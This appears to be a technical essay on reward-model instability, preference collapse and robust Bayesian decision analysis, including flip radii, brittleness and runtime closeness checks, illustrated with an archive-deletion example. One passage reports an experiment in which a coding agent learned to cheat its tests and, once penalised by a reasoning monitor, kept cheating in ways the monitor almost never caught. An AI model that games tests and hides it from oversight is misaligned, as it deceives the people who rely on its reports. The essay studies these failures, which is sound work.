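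The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake. Freedman and colleagues explain that the belief usually didn't move far enough to change the optimal policy. But in the last row, the largest regret was 24.7, about half the total for that row. In the worst cases, the person chose the least bad of several poor routes, and every other route on the robot's list was better than that one. The robot therefore treated the worst route on its list as the person's favourite, and inferred that the person liked long routes through lava.

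A more realistic mistake also hurt the robot's performance. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This one wrong assumption gave a regret of 0.67.

The loss was zero in most cases and large in a few, as one would expect if each optimal policy stays optimal across a whole region of beliefs. The researchers computed the optimal policies exactly, so training noise can't explain the differences. But most of the cases came from randomly chosen lists, so the results don't show how often people and robots would disagree in practice.

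### How strong preferences make reward models unstable

Reward models for language models can be sensitive to small shifts because of comparisons on which almost everyone agrees. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) studied how a change in one predicted preference affects another in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose 99% of people prefer answer A to a bad answer C, 98% prefer B to C, and nobody has compared A with B. The model calculates the missing preference from the odds, which are 99 to 1 for A over C and 49 to 1 for B over C. Dividing them gives odds of 99/49, or about 2 to 1, for A over B, so the model predicts that 67% of people will prefer A to B.

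Suppose two training runs on the same data end with slightly different probabilities that A is preferred to C. If one run gives 99.99%, its predicted probability that A is preferred to B rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, which doesn't match its formula.) If the other run gives 98.01%, A and B are almost tied. At 97.9%, B scores higher, so a policy that always gives the higher-scoring answer would switch from A to B.

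The problem arises only near 0% or 100%. If people were evenly split between A and C and between B and C, a change of one percentage point in the share preferring A to C would change the prediction for A over B by about one point. In the example with 99% and 98%, the prediction changes about 22 times as fast. Near certainty, a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in score: the gap in score between A and C is 3.9 at 98.01% and 9.2 at 99.99%. These two probabilities are hard to tell apart using data, because even at 98.01%, all of a hundred comparisons will favour A about 13% of the time.

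This sensitivity is a mathematical property of the Bradley–Terry model, so it also applies to current reward models that use Bradley–Terry. How much it matters depends on how often the training data compare good answers only with bad ones. Comparing A and B directly would determine the gap between their rewards.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

Developers can see how firmly their data determine a reward by training the same model several times. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then turned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

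The 25 models' accuracy on held-out examples varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. For instance, the largest models picked the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, at every model size and for both summaries and chat assistant replies.

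Picking the top answer turns a small difference in scores into a different choice, just as the archive assistant's choice switches at p = 0.5. Some of these disagreements were probably between answers of nearly equal quality, where either choice would do. But other reward models, especially those from a different pretraining run, gave the winning answers lower scores than the model that picked them did. Part of this drop is expected, because the highest of 16 scores is usually partly luck. The larger drop across pretraining runs suggests that models from the same run also share mistakes.

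As the researchers trained a summarising model on one reward model, it became tuned to that reward model, and the other reward models' rankings of its outputs increasingly diverged. The divergence was greater when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak.

Averaging several reward models reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, ensembles of models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run, and both did better than one model. But the ensembles still made the mistakes that all their models had in common. Assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answers, and summarisers trained for accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

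These experiments are from 2023 and used models that are small by current standards, so the exact rates may no longer hold. More recently, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines, for each answer, the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip the sign of the answer's *advantage*. The advantage is how much better the answer scores than expected, and training makes the answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. This measure is more informative than the reward model's overall accuracy about how easily errors in the reward model could reverse a training step.

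### How a 51–49 split becomes a single answer

A policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward model can still ignore the preferences of almost half the people it represents. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this *preference collapse*. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B. An accurate Bradley–Terry model scores A only 0.04 higher, but a policy that maximises the score always answers A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the same result as a theorem about training without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

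With the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model, r is the score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the policy chooses A this often:

| Penalty weight β | If 49% of people prefer A | If 51% of people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% |
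| 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% |

A shift of two percentage points in people's preferences therefore has almost no effect on the policy at β = 1 but nearly reverses it at β = 0.01. Always choosing A loses no reward by the reward model's scores, but it gives the 49% who prefer B the answer they like less every time.

A heavy penalty can cause collapse too, because it keeps the trained model's choices close to the starting model's. If the starting model chooses A 99 times out of 100, then at β = 1 the trained model chooses A about 99% of the time whether 49% or 51% of people prefer it. The policy is stable because it barely responds to what people want.

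Xiao and colleagues found such lopsided starting models in practice. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, the starting model gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. A language model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), so ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an answer about a thousand times less likely.

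They then replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. The resulting optimal policy matches the reward model's preferences, at least among answers that are plausible under the starting model. The mismatch, measured by KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so much of it remained. Both models are now old. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't depend on the model, but these experiments don't show how lopsided current starting models are.

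### Retraining a language model on a slightly changed reward

Xu, whose theorems explain why a small change in reward can break a tie, also tested the idea on a large model. Xu started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and trained it on three kinds of prompt, about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each.

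Xu compared a baseline, Model-1, with two variants. Model-2 was trained on the same prompts in the same proportions, but with a slightly modified safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to label as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences in scores on safety and human-values tests that were unlike the training data. Xu takes this as strong evidence that small changes in reward can cause large changes in policy.

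The paper does not report how much the modification to the safety reward model changed its scores or what share of comparisons it reversed. Without either figure, readers cannot calculate how much the policy changed per unit of change in the reward. A modification that seems slight to an engineer could have substantially changed the scores of many answers.

Xu also does not report repeated runs with the same settings. Training involves random sampling, and Xu acknowledges that results commonly vary from run to run. Both comparisons use Model-1 as the baseline, so one unusual run of it could make both changes look important. Xu says that two different training frameworks gave similar final performance, which suggests that the noise may be modest, but gives no figures. The benchmark results appear only in a chart.

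The penalty for drift in these runs had a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, the formula above would turn even a 51–49 split into near-certainty if training reached its optimum and the scores kept their original scale. Real training stops well before the optimum, and Xu's method rescales rewards within each group of answers. Large shifts are therefore plausible, but we can't tell from these runs how small a change could cause one.

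Xu also reinterprets other researchers' experiments as examples of sudden policy changes. In one, a coding agent learned to cheat on its tests, so the researchers added a penalty whenever a monitor caught the agent planning to cheat in its written reasoning. The agent then cheated somewhat less often, but the monitor almost never noticed when it did. Xu concedes that it is unknown how much the penalty changed the reward.

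In another experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to write reasoning of a requested length by subtracting 0.0003 from its reward for each token (a word or part of a word) above or below the target. The penalty is small per token, but an answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, when a correct answer earns only 1. The experiment shows that an extra reward can separate policies that were tied on correctness, but not that a negligible change in reward can do so.

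### Varying the belief in known steps

Few studies change an agent's belief by a small, known amount and then measure its policy. Freedman and colleagues come closest by tracing a mistake's effects from the belief through the mean reward to the policy. But they report only how much more or less certain the robot became, and a belief can change a lot while certainty stays the same, as when an assistant moves from p = 0.3 to p = 0.7.

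A direct test would keep the candidate rewards fixed and change only their weights. Researchers could take two reward models like the 25 that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for each task, combine them with weights of 0.49 and 0.51, swap the weights, and count how often the highest-scoring of 16 answers changes. This would take little compute, since no language model would have to be retrained. Testing policies trained on each set of weights would take far more, because each set would need several training runs to separate the effect of the belief from ordinary variation.

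Such a test would also have to look at individual prompts. When many prompts depend on the same uncertain fact about what people want, their answers can all flip together, like the 1,000 files in the archive. An average score could miss even a change that widespread if some answers improve and others get worse.

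## How far can the prior be wrong before the decision changes?

An agent's belief depends partly on its prior, which designers often choose because it is easy to compute with. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines *robust Bayesian analysis* as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. To apply it to the prior, the analyst considers every prior within some distance of the chosen one, rather than a few alternatives, works out the posterior for each, and reports the range of answers. A decision is robust if the same policy is best under all of these priors. This test is stricter than Kadane and Chuang's stability, which lets the decision change as long as little is lost.

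### From one prior to a class

Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors with Unimodality Preserving Contaminations*, traces the approach to I. J. Good, who held that vague prior knowledge can be expressed only by a class of distributions. James Berger revived the idea in 1984 and laid its foundations. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger as saying that an answer is good only if it roughly matches the Bayesian answer for "any reasonable sampling model and prior distribution". The sampling model links hypotheses to data, and in reward learning it describes how a person with a given reward function behaves.

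The usual class comes from Peter Huber, who introduced it into Bayesian analysis in 1973. An *ε-contamination class* contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the base prior that the designer wrote down, q is some other distribution (the contamination), and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the designer trusts 90% of the base prior and lets the other 10% go anywhere that q is allowed to put it. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, call this an attractive way to model uncertainty about a prior, with ε standing for the amount of error that the designer thinks possible.

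The class is also easy to compute with. For a finite list of hypotheses, *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes it as a solid whose corners each put all the contamination on a single hypothesis. The highest and lowest posterior probabilities occur at corners, so the analyst needs to check only one prior per hypothesis. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) notes that if the space of possibilities is compact, the class contains exactly those distributions that never exceed its upper limit on the probability of any event, so these limits describe the class completely.

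### The lowest and highest posterior

Let x be the evidence and ℓ(R) the likelihood of x under reward function R. Let m be the overall probability of x under the base prior, which is the average of ℓ(R) weighted by π₀. For a set A of reward functions, write P₀(A | x) for its posterior probability under the base prior, and Aᶜ for all the reward functions outside A. Finally, let r(A) be the largest value of ℓ(R)/m for any R in A, and let ε\* = ε/(1 − ε). If q can be any distribution, then

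lowest P(A | x) = P₀(A | x) / (1 + ε\* r(Aᶜ))

highest P(A | x) = (P₀(A | x) + ε\* r(A)) / (1 + ε\* r(A))

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) prove these formulas, which are Huber's, in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*. The posterior probability of A is lowest when all the contamination is on the reward function outside A that best fits the evidence. Before rescaling, A then has weight (1 − ε)m P₀(A | x), and the total weight is (1 − ε)m plus ε times that reward function's likelihood. The lowest probability is A's weight divided by the total. The probability is highest when all the contamination is on the best-fitting reward function inside A.

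Suppose the archive assistant starts with an even prior and sees evidence with likelihood 0.06 under H1 (remove the old files) and 0.04 under H2 (keep them). Then m = 0.05 and the posterior for H1 is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, so the assistant deletes the files. With ε = 0.1, ε\* is 1/9, r(H1) is 1.2 and r(H2) is 0.8. The posterior for H1 can then range from 0.6/1.089 = 0.551 to 0.733/1.133 = 0.647. Deleting is best whenever this posterior is above 0.5, so no contamination of this size changes the decision.

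Whether a decision is robust depends on both the range and the boundary. If a wrongful deletion is worth −100, the boundary is at about 0.85, and Keep is the robust choice over the same range.

### The flip radius

The *flip radius* is the smallest ε at which some prior in the class changes the decision. In the archive, the most damaging contamination puts all its probability on H2, so the prior probability of H1 falls to 0.5(1 − ε). Since the evidence favours H1 by 3 to 2, the two hypotheses are equally probable after the evidence when H1 has a prior probability of 0.4, which happens at ε = 0.2. The designer could therefore be wrong about a fifth of the prior, in the worst possible direction, before the assistant ought to switch.

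The calculation extends to any number of candidates. Let M be the margin of the chosen policy over a rival under the base posterior, and let D(R) be the value of the chosen policy minus the value of the rival if R is the true reward. With all the contamination on R, the chosen policy's lead before rescaling is

(1 − ε) m M + ε ℓ(R) D(R)

This reaches zero only if R favours the rival, and it does so when

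ε / (1 − ε) = m M / (ℓ(R) × |D(R)|)

The reward function with the largest product of likelihood and loss sets the radius. For H2 the right-hand side is 0.05 × 4 / (0.04 × 20) = 0.25, which again gives ε = 0.2. With several rival reward functions, the analyst calculates ε for each and takes the smallest. A large margin doesn't guarantee a large radius, because a rival with a high likelihood and a large loss can change the decision with little prior weight.

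### A reward function missing from the list

So far, the contamination has only moved probability between H1 and H2. A more serious error is to leave the owner's real wish out of the set of reward functions considered. Suppose there is a third reward function, H3, under which the owner wants the old files passed to a colleague. The evidence has a likelihood of 0.9 under H3. The base prior gives H3 no probability, but the contamination can give it some.

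With ε = 0.1 and all the contamination on H3, the prior probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.027, 0.018 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.2, 0.133 and 0.667. The posterior for H1 falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The formula gives the same value, with r(H3) = 0.9/0.05 = 18.

H1 is still 1.5 times as probable as H2, but that ratio alone no longer determines which action is better. If Delete and Keep are equally good under H3, Delete is still better overall. But if Delete scores −10 under H3 and Keep scores +10, because the colleague can still collect the files, Keep is now ahead by 12 points and the flip radius is only 0.011. An unconsidered policy, such as sending the files to the colleague, may be better than either.

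The evidence has also widened the range of possible beliefs about H1. The class with ε = 0.1 allowed probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55 before the evidence, and allows 0.2 to 0.647 after it. Statisticians call this *dilation*, which means that the new range contains the old one and extends beyond it (Sprungk, 2019, *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*).

The low value of m is some reason to suspect that the prior omits an important hypothesis. Both listed hypotheses made the evidence improbable, so an unlisted one that predicted it could gain a lot of probability. Al-Labadi and Evans connect this to *prior-data conflict*, in which the true value lies in the tails of the prior. They study inferences that rank hypotheses by how much the evidence has raised their probability, and show that these are robust when there is no such conflict, but may not be when there is.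 The ranking is the same for any prior over the listed hypotheses, so the best-supported one never changes. An assistant that chose by this ranking would favour H1 over H2 whatever its prior, but it would ignore how much harm a wrongful deletion would do.

### Contaminating the posterior instead

An analyst could also contaminate the assistant's final belief. The numbers can then be very different. If the prior is contaminated by a share ε, Al-Labadi and Evans show that the contamination's share of the posterior is

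ε_x = ε m_q / ((1 − ε)m + ε m_q)

where m_q is the probability of the evidence under the contamination. With ε = 0.1, a contamination on H2 ends up with 8% of the posterior, because H2 fits slightly worse than average. A contamination on H3 ends up with 67%.

Contaminating the posterior directly skips this step. Replacing 10% of the assistant's final belief puts the probability of H1 between 0.54 and 0.64, and the flip radius is 1/6, or about 0.17. Adding H3 with the scores above leaves the radius at 1/6, because H3's share is now set after the evidence has arrived, so the evidence can't increase it.

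Contaminating the posterior suits errors that arise when computing it, such as those from a sampler that has not run long enough. Doubts about the designer's original list of hypotheses belong in the prior. Expressing them as a 10% contamination of the posterior assumes that any omitted hypothesis would have at most 10% probability after the evidence, which is a much stronger claim than giving it at most 10% beforehand.

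### How the choice of class changes the verdict

Allowing every possible q is the most cautious choice, but it includes contaminations that few people would believe. Berger and Berliner also consider contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak, and contaminations that keep the whole prior single-peaked. Sivaganesan and Berger worked out the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities for single-peaked contaminations.

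An example from Sivaganesan shows how much the answer depends on which changes to the prior are allowed. An unknown number θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and the analyst observes θ plus normal noise of variance 1. If the observation is 1, the usual 95% interval for θ runs from −0.93 to 2.27. Now suppose 10% of the prior's weight goes to another distribution, and the combined prior must still have a single peak at 0. Across all such priors, the interval's posterior probability stays between 0.945 and 0.951. If the other distribution can take any form, Huber's formulas give a range of 0.862 to 0.959.

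Both ranges widen when the observation is more surprising. For an observation of 3, the 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 3.60. Its probability lies between 0.861 and 0.963 if a single peak is required, and between 0.55 and 0.97 otherwise. Requiring a single peak narrows the range because it prevents the contamination from concentrating just outside the interval, where the likelihood is still high.

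The condition makes sense when the unknown is a single quantity, such as the reward at a goal, but it has no meaning for H1 and H2, which have no natural order. It would also be hard to justify for many reward-learning problems, because beliefs over reward functions typically have several peaks, as Ramachandran and Amir found.

A *total variation* class, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* defines it, lets the probability of any event change by up to ε. A *density-ratio* class limits the factor by which the odds between two events can change. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) also considers geometric contamination, in which the prior is proportional to π₀^(1−ε) × q^ε. If q gives H1 zero probability, so does the resulting prior for any positive ε. The probability q gives each hypothesis therefore needs a lower limit,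 which is 0.1 for both H1 and H2 in the table below.

James Watson and Chris Holmes, in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), start from a reference distribution, which may be a posterior. They consider every distribution whose KL divergence from it is at most C, and find the range of expected loss for each action. In the archive, every class gives a different limit:

| Class | What the limit restricts | Limit at which Delete can flip | The same with H3 allowed |
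|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination of the prior | Share of the prior replaced | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| Total variation around the prior | Change in any event's probability | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Density ratio around the prior | Factor applied to the odds | 1.5 | H3 stays at zero |
| Geometric contamination of the prior | Exponent on the contamination | 0.18 | H3 stays at zero |
| ε-contamination of the posterior | Share of the posterior replaced | 0.17 | 0.17 |
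| KL ball around the posterior | Divergence from the posterior | 0.02 | H3 stays at zero |

The limits have different units, so a larger number doesn't mean a safer decision. The limits for ε-contamination of the prior and for total variation are both amounts of probability, but even they differ by a factor of two. A contamination of 0.2 moves the prior probability of H1 by only 0.1, because half of the probability it replaces was already on H2.

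The last column matters more because three of the classes can never give probability to a hypothesis that the designer left out. Under those classes, the decision would look equally robust whether or not H3 existed. A designer who uses one of them has to put a catch-all hypothesis in the base prior. Even then, the density-ratio class keeps the probability of that hypothesis small. If H3 starts at 0.001, the odds factor needed to change the decision falls only from 1.5 to 1.44. An ε-contamination class with ε = 0.1 would let the same hypothesis start at about 0.1, which would change the decision.

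*Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) criticises KL balls as abstract. An expert can say what a 10% chance of error means but has no similar intuition for a divergence of 0.02, so the limit has to be set case by case. It also objects that the worst distribution in the ball would generally not be a true posterior for every possible data set, unless one accepts priors that depend on the data.

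### Brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves that, for some very small neighbourhoods around a Bayesian model, the posterior answer can be almost anything. The paper calls this *brittleness*.

Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, meaning that small errors in the inputs cause only small errors in the answer. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times and gets ten heads, so the probability that it is the unfair coin is 0.91. If the "fair" coins actually land heads 49% of the time, the correct probability is about 0.93.

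Fine measurements change this. Suppose the archive's log records the time of a deletion to the millisecond, and the assistant assumes that the owner is equally likely to act at any moment of an eight-hour day. Now suppose the model is changed so that an owner who wants old files gone never acts in the millisecond that appears in the log. The day has 28.8 million milliseconds, so nobody could tell the two models apart by watching the owner. But under the changed model the log entry is impossible if H1 is true, so the posterior for H1 falls from 0.6 to 0. If the log recorded only that the owner deleted a file, the posterior would hardly change.

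Owhadi and colleagues construct a similar case for a quantity between 0 and 1. A single measurement of 0.5 gives an estimated mean of 0.5. They then change the distribution for nearly every parameter value so that a reading in a narrow window around 0.5 becomes a billion times less likely. The exception is a group of parameter values that put the mean near 1. The same measurement now gives an estimate close to 1, and a mirror-image change gives an estimate close to 0. Hong and colleagues used a similar narrow window to show that a nearly correct model of a person can lead to a badly wrong reward.

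Owhadi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for changes to the model. They assume that, under every parameter value, the probability of any particular reading shrinks to zero as the measurements become finer. Then, for any positive amount of change to the model, there is a resolution beyond which changes of that size can move the posterior estimate across the whole range of values that the base prior allowed. This holds for any data and any number of observations. They measure the change by total variation or by the Prokhorov metric, a looser distance.

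Another theorem concerns classes of priors that a designer defines by listing some of their features. Suppose the goal is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the designer specifies a prior for its first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ). The prior estimate of the mean is 0.5. After one observation with precision δ, some prior in the class gives an estimate of at least

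1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

With k = 1 and δ equal to one millionth, this is 0.90. Specifying more moments does not fix the problem, although the measurement must then be finer for it to occur. Any finite list of features leaves infinitely many others unspecified, and these can be chosen so that a worst-case prior fits the data.

### Which neighbourhoods are reasonable?

These priors depend on the data, which can make them seem contrived. Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst-case priors always depend on the data. Huber's formulas also base the choice of contamination on the likelihoods. Rejecting brittleness for this reason would mean rejecting the rest of robust Bayesian analysis too.

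Another reply is that the worst priors make the observed data extremely improbable. To test whether ruling this out would help, Owhadi and colleagues required every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. In their example, the highest prior estimate is 0.5. The highest posterior estimate is also 0.5 when α = 1, but rises to 0.8 when α = 2 and 0.99 when α = 10. At α = 1 the data are equally probable under every hypothesis, so nothing can be learned from them, which makes the answer perfectly robust. They conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness.

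If the limit applies separately to each observation, with a factor of γ, the highest estimate after n observations is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). With γ = 1.1, this estimate is 0.87 after 10 observations and 0.99 after 25.

The archive decision is less sensitive to these errors because its hypotheses make clearly different predictions. If each likelihood may be wrong by a factor of 1.1, the odds on H1 after one observation lie between 1.24 and 1.82 instead of at 1.5, so the agent still chooses Delete. With more observations of the same kind, even the lowest possible odds keep growing. The errors can offset the evidence only if the error factor γ is at least √1.5, or about 1.22.

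In reply, Sprungk proves that, for a fixed set of observed data, a small enough change to the prior or to the log-likelihood produces a proportionately small change in the posterior. This is compatible with the brittleness theorems because they use a different measure of distance between models. Owhadi and colleagues treat two models as close if, under every hypothesis, they give nearly the same distribution over all the data that might have arrived. Sprungk compares the log-likelihoods of the data that did arrive, averaged over the hypotheses. By his measure, the altered model of the owner is infinitely far from the original, since it makes the actual log entry impossible under H1. He also points out that a class of priors defined by a few moments is quite different from a small ball around one prior.

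Sprungk's measure is the better guide when a designer knows roughly how well each candidate explains the observed data. If the designer knows only that the model is about right on average, the error at the observed data could still be large. This risk is smaller for an assistant that records coarse choices between a few options than for one that draws inferences from exact timings or positions. Designers can also reduce the risk by coarsening their data, but the assistant then learns more slowly.

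Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar limitation in their work on wrong models of human behaviour. By their definition, a learner fails the test if there is a single counterexample, even if it would learn a nearly correct reward function for most people. Worst-case results show what can happen within a class, but not how common it is.

### Does more data help?

More data usually makes a decision safer if the true reward function is among the hypotheses. In the archive, each further observation with a likelihood of 0.06 under H1 and 0.04 under H2 multiplies the odds of H1 over H2 by 1.5. When only H1 and H2 are possible, the flip radius rises from 0.2 after one observation to 0.38 after two and 0.77 after five.

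If H3 is possible and gives each observation a likelihood of 0.9, the same evidence has the opposite effect. The flip radius falls from 0.011 to about 0.00125 after two observations and about 0.0001 after three. An assistant that considered only H1 and H2 would become steadily more confident in Delete.

Sprungk found that this growing sensitivity is general. If the likelihoods are scaled so that the largest is 1, and Z is their average under the prior, then a change in the prior changes the posterior by at most 2/Z times as much (both measured in total variation). For H1 and H2 alone, 2/Z is 2.4, and including H3 raises it to 36. As data accumulate, fewer hypotheses fit them well, so Z shrinks and 2/Z grows.

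The well-known result that enough data will overwhelm the prior requires the prior to give some probability to the neighbourhood of the truth, and a tiny change can remove that probability. Sprungk cuts a small region around the true value out of a continuous prior. This makes little difference at first, but with enough data the original posterior concentrates on the true value while the altered one concentrates elsewhere. Owhadi and colleagues describe the reverse, in which the original prior excludes the truth and a small contamination adds it. An ε-contamination class allows this kind of addition but not the removal, because every prior in the class keeps at least 1 − ε of the base prior's weight on each hypothesis.

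Evidence also can't resolve every uncertainty about losses. In *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, Abraham and Cadre (2004) studied how quickly the range of best decisions converges as observations accumulate. For smooth problems, the gap between this range and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The range narrows to a single decision if the class contains only well-behaved priors that all give the truth some weight, but it may remain wide if the loss function is uncertain.

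In one example, a builder must choose the height of a dam but is unsure of the exact loss function. A higher dam costs more but reduces flood damage. After 100 simulated observations of peak water levels, the best height lay anywhere between 2.7 and 7.7 metres. More observations would not narrow this range much, because it would still be about 5 metres wide even if the builder knew the distribution of floods exactly. A reward-learning agent is in a similar position when two candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour. Watching that behaviour never changes the odds between them, so it can't correct an error in the prior odds.

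### Reward posteriors

Nobody appears to have published an ε-contamination analysis of a posterior over reward functions or calculated a flip radius for a reward-learning agent. The closest work is about wrong models of the person. Skalse and Abate allow for prior knowledge by restricting the set of rewards the learner considers, but they don't vary the prior over a class.

Many reward-learning methods describe a reward function as a weighted sum of *features*, such as speed or distance from obstacles, and learn only the weights. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that accuracy depends on choosing features that capture every aspect of what the expert wants. If a feature is missing, no setting of the weights can express the true reward, so contaminating the prior over weights doesn't help. The contamination has to include reward functions that the features can't describe.

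An analyst could still use the flip-radius formula here by searching for the reward function that best combines a good fit to the demonstrations with a large loss for the chosen policy. The search takes a lot of computation because each candidate requires solving a planning problem. The analyst also needs m, which ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't supply.

For discrete records, the flip radius has a lower bound that can be computed without a search. No likelihood can exceed 1, even under an unknown reward function. So if no policy can lose more than B relative to another, ε/(1 − ε) at the flip radius is at least mM/B. In the archive, this bound is 0.05 × 4 / 20 = 0.01, close to the 0.011 for H3. But m shrinks with every observation. After 20 choices that the listed rewards predicted with probability 0.7 each, m is about 0.0008. Even if the margin M is still a fifth of B, the bound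 then guarantees that an omitted reward function won't change the decision only if its prior probability is below about 1 in 6,000.

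## How can a running system tell that a decision is close?

Finding the flip radius, the smallest contamination of the prior that changes a decision, requires a search that few systems could run for every decision. Faster checks can start from a table of each policy's value under each of a few hundred reward functions sampled from the posterior. Since a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by its expected visits to each state, the system can calculate those visits once per policy and reuse them for every sample.

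As before, D(R) is the value of the chosen policy minus the value of a rival if R is the true reward function. The average of D(R) over the samples estimates the margin M. For an assistant that chooses Delete in the archive, D is 20 under H1 and −20 under H2.

### Comparing the margin with its spread

The simplest check is to divide the margin by the standard deviation of D. At p = 0.51 the ratio is 0.4/20, or 0.02, and at p = 0.7 it is 8/18.3, or 0.44. A ratio near zero means the chosen policy's expected lead is small compared with what it could gain or lose.

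The system has to use how much the difference between the two policies' scores varies across reward models, not how much either score varies. Suppose one reward model gives answer A a score of 5 and answer B a score of 4, and another gives them 1 and 0. Each answer's score varies by 4, but A leads by 1 under both models. Bradley–Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, so the 4-point shift shared by both answers may mean nothing.

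The system can also use the standard deviation to check whether it has drawn enough samples. The sampling error of the margin is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. At p = 0.51, 1,000 samples give an error of about 0.63, which is larger than the margin, so sampling error alone would make the assistant choose Keep about a quarter of the time.

This check can fail without warning when most of the expected loss comes from an improbable hypothesis. Suppose a wrongful deletion is worth −1,000,000 and p is 0.9999. Keeping the files is better by about 80 points, but nine times out of ten a set of 1,000 samples contains no case of H2. When that happens, D is 20 in every sample, so the spread is zero and deletion looks completely safe.

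### Counting the samples that disagree

The system can also find the best policy for each sampled reward function and calculate the share of samples where that policy differs from the chosen one. In the archive, this share is 49% at p = 0.51 and 30% at p = 0.7. The remaining share estimates the probability that the chosen policy is optimal, which is also how often Thompson sampling would choose it.

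In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, Guo, Ho and Singh (2025) derive such probabilities exactly for an agent that stores a separate value for each state and action. This takes too much computation as the numbers of states and actions grow, so they use samples instead. They warn that an ordinary Markov chain can get stuck around one peak of the posterior, so its samples may all agree only because they come from the same peak. They reduce this risk by moving a population of samples through a series of gradually sharper distributions.

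An ensemble of reward models gives a coarser estimate of how much of the posterior favours each action. If 30% of the posterior favours Keep and the rest favours Delete, five independently drawn models will still all favour Delete 17% of the time.

The share of disagreeing samples doesn't account for how much each policy could lose. If a wrongful deletion scores −100 and p is 0.9, only 10% of samples disagree with Delete, but the ratio of margin to spread is 0.18. With the original scores and p = 0.7, 30% of samples disagree and the ratio is 0.44. The first decision is therefore closer, even though fewer samples disagree with it.

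A large set of actions can cause the opposite error. The assistant could delete 1,000 files in a huge number of different orders, and tiny errors in the learned scores could make a different order best in almost every sample. Disagreement would approach 100% with nothing at stake. To avoid this, the system can count a sample only when the chosen policy falls short of the best one by more than the owner would notice. (The average shortfall is the expected value of perfect information, which can help an agent decide whether to ask.)

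Disagreement measures how uncertain the agent is about the truth, not how easily an error in its belief would change the decision. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, by Watson and Holmes, offers a more direct test of the latter. The system repeatedly gives the samples new random weights and finds the policy with the highest expected value under those weights, then reports how often each policy comes out best. A setting α controls how closely the new weights follow the old ones and works roughly like the number of observations behind the belief. In the archive with α = 100, Keep comes out best 42% of the time at p = 0.51, but less than once in 10,000 draws at p = 0.7.

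Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, criticise other parts of Watson and Holmes's work but find this test particularly relevant when the list of options is finite. The designer still has to choose α, and a large enough α makes any decision look safe unless the options are exactly tied.

### Plotting where the losses fall

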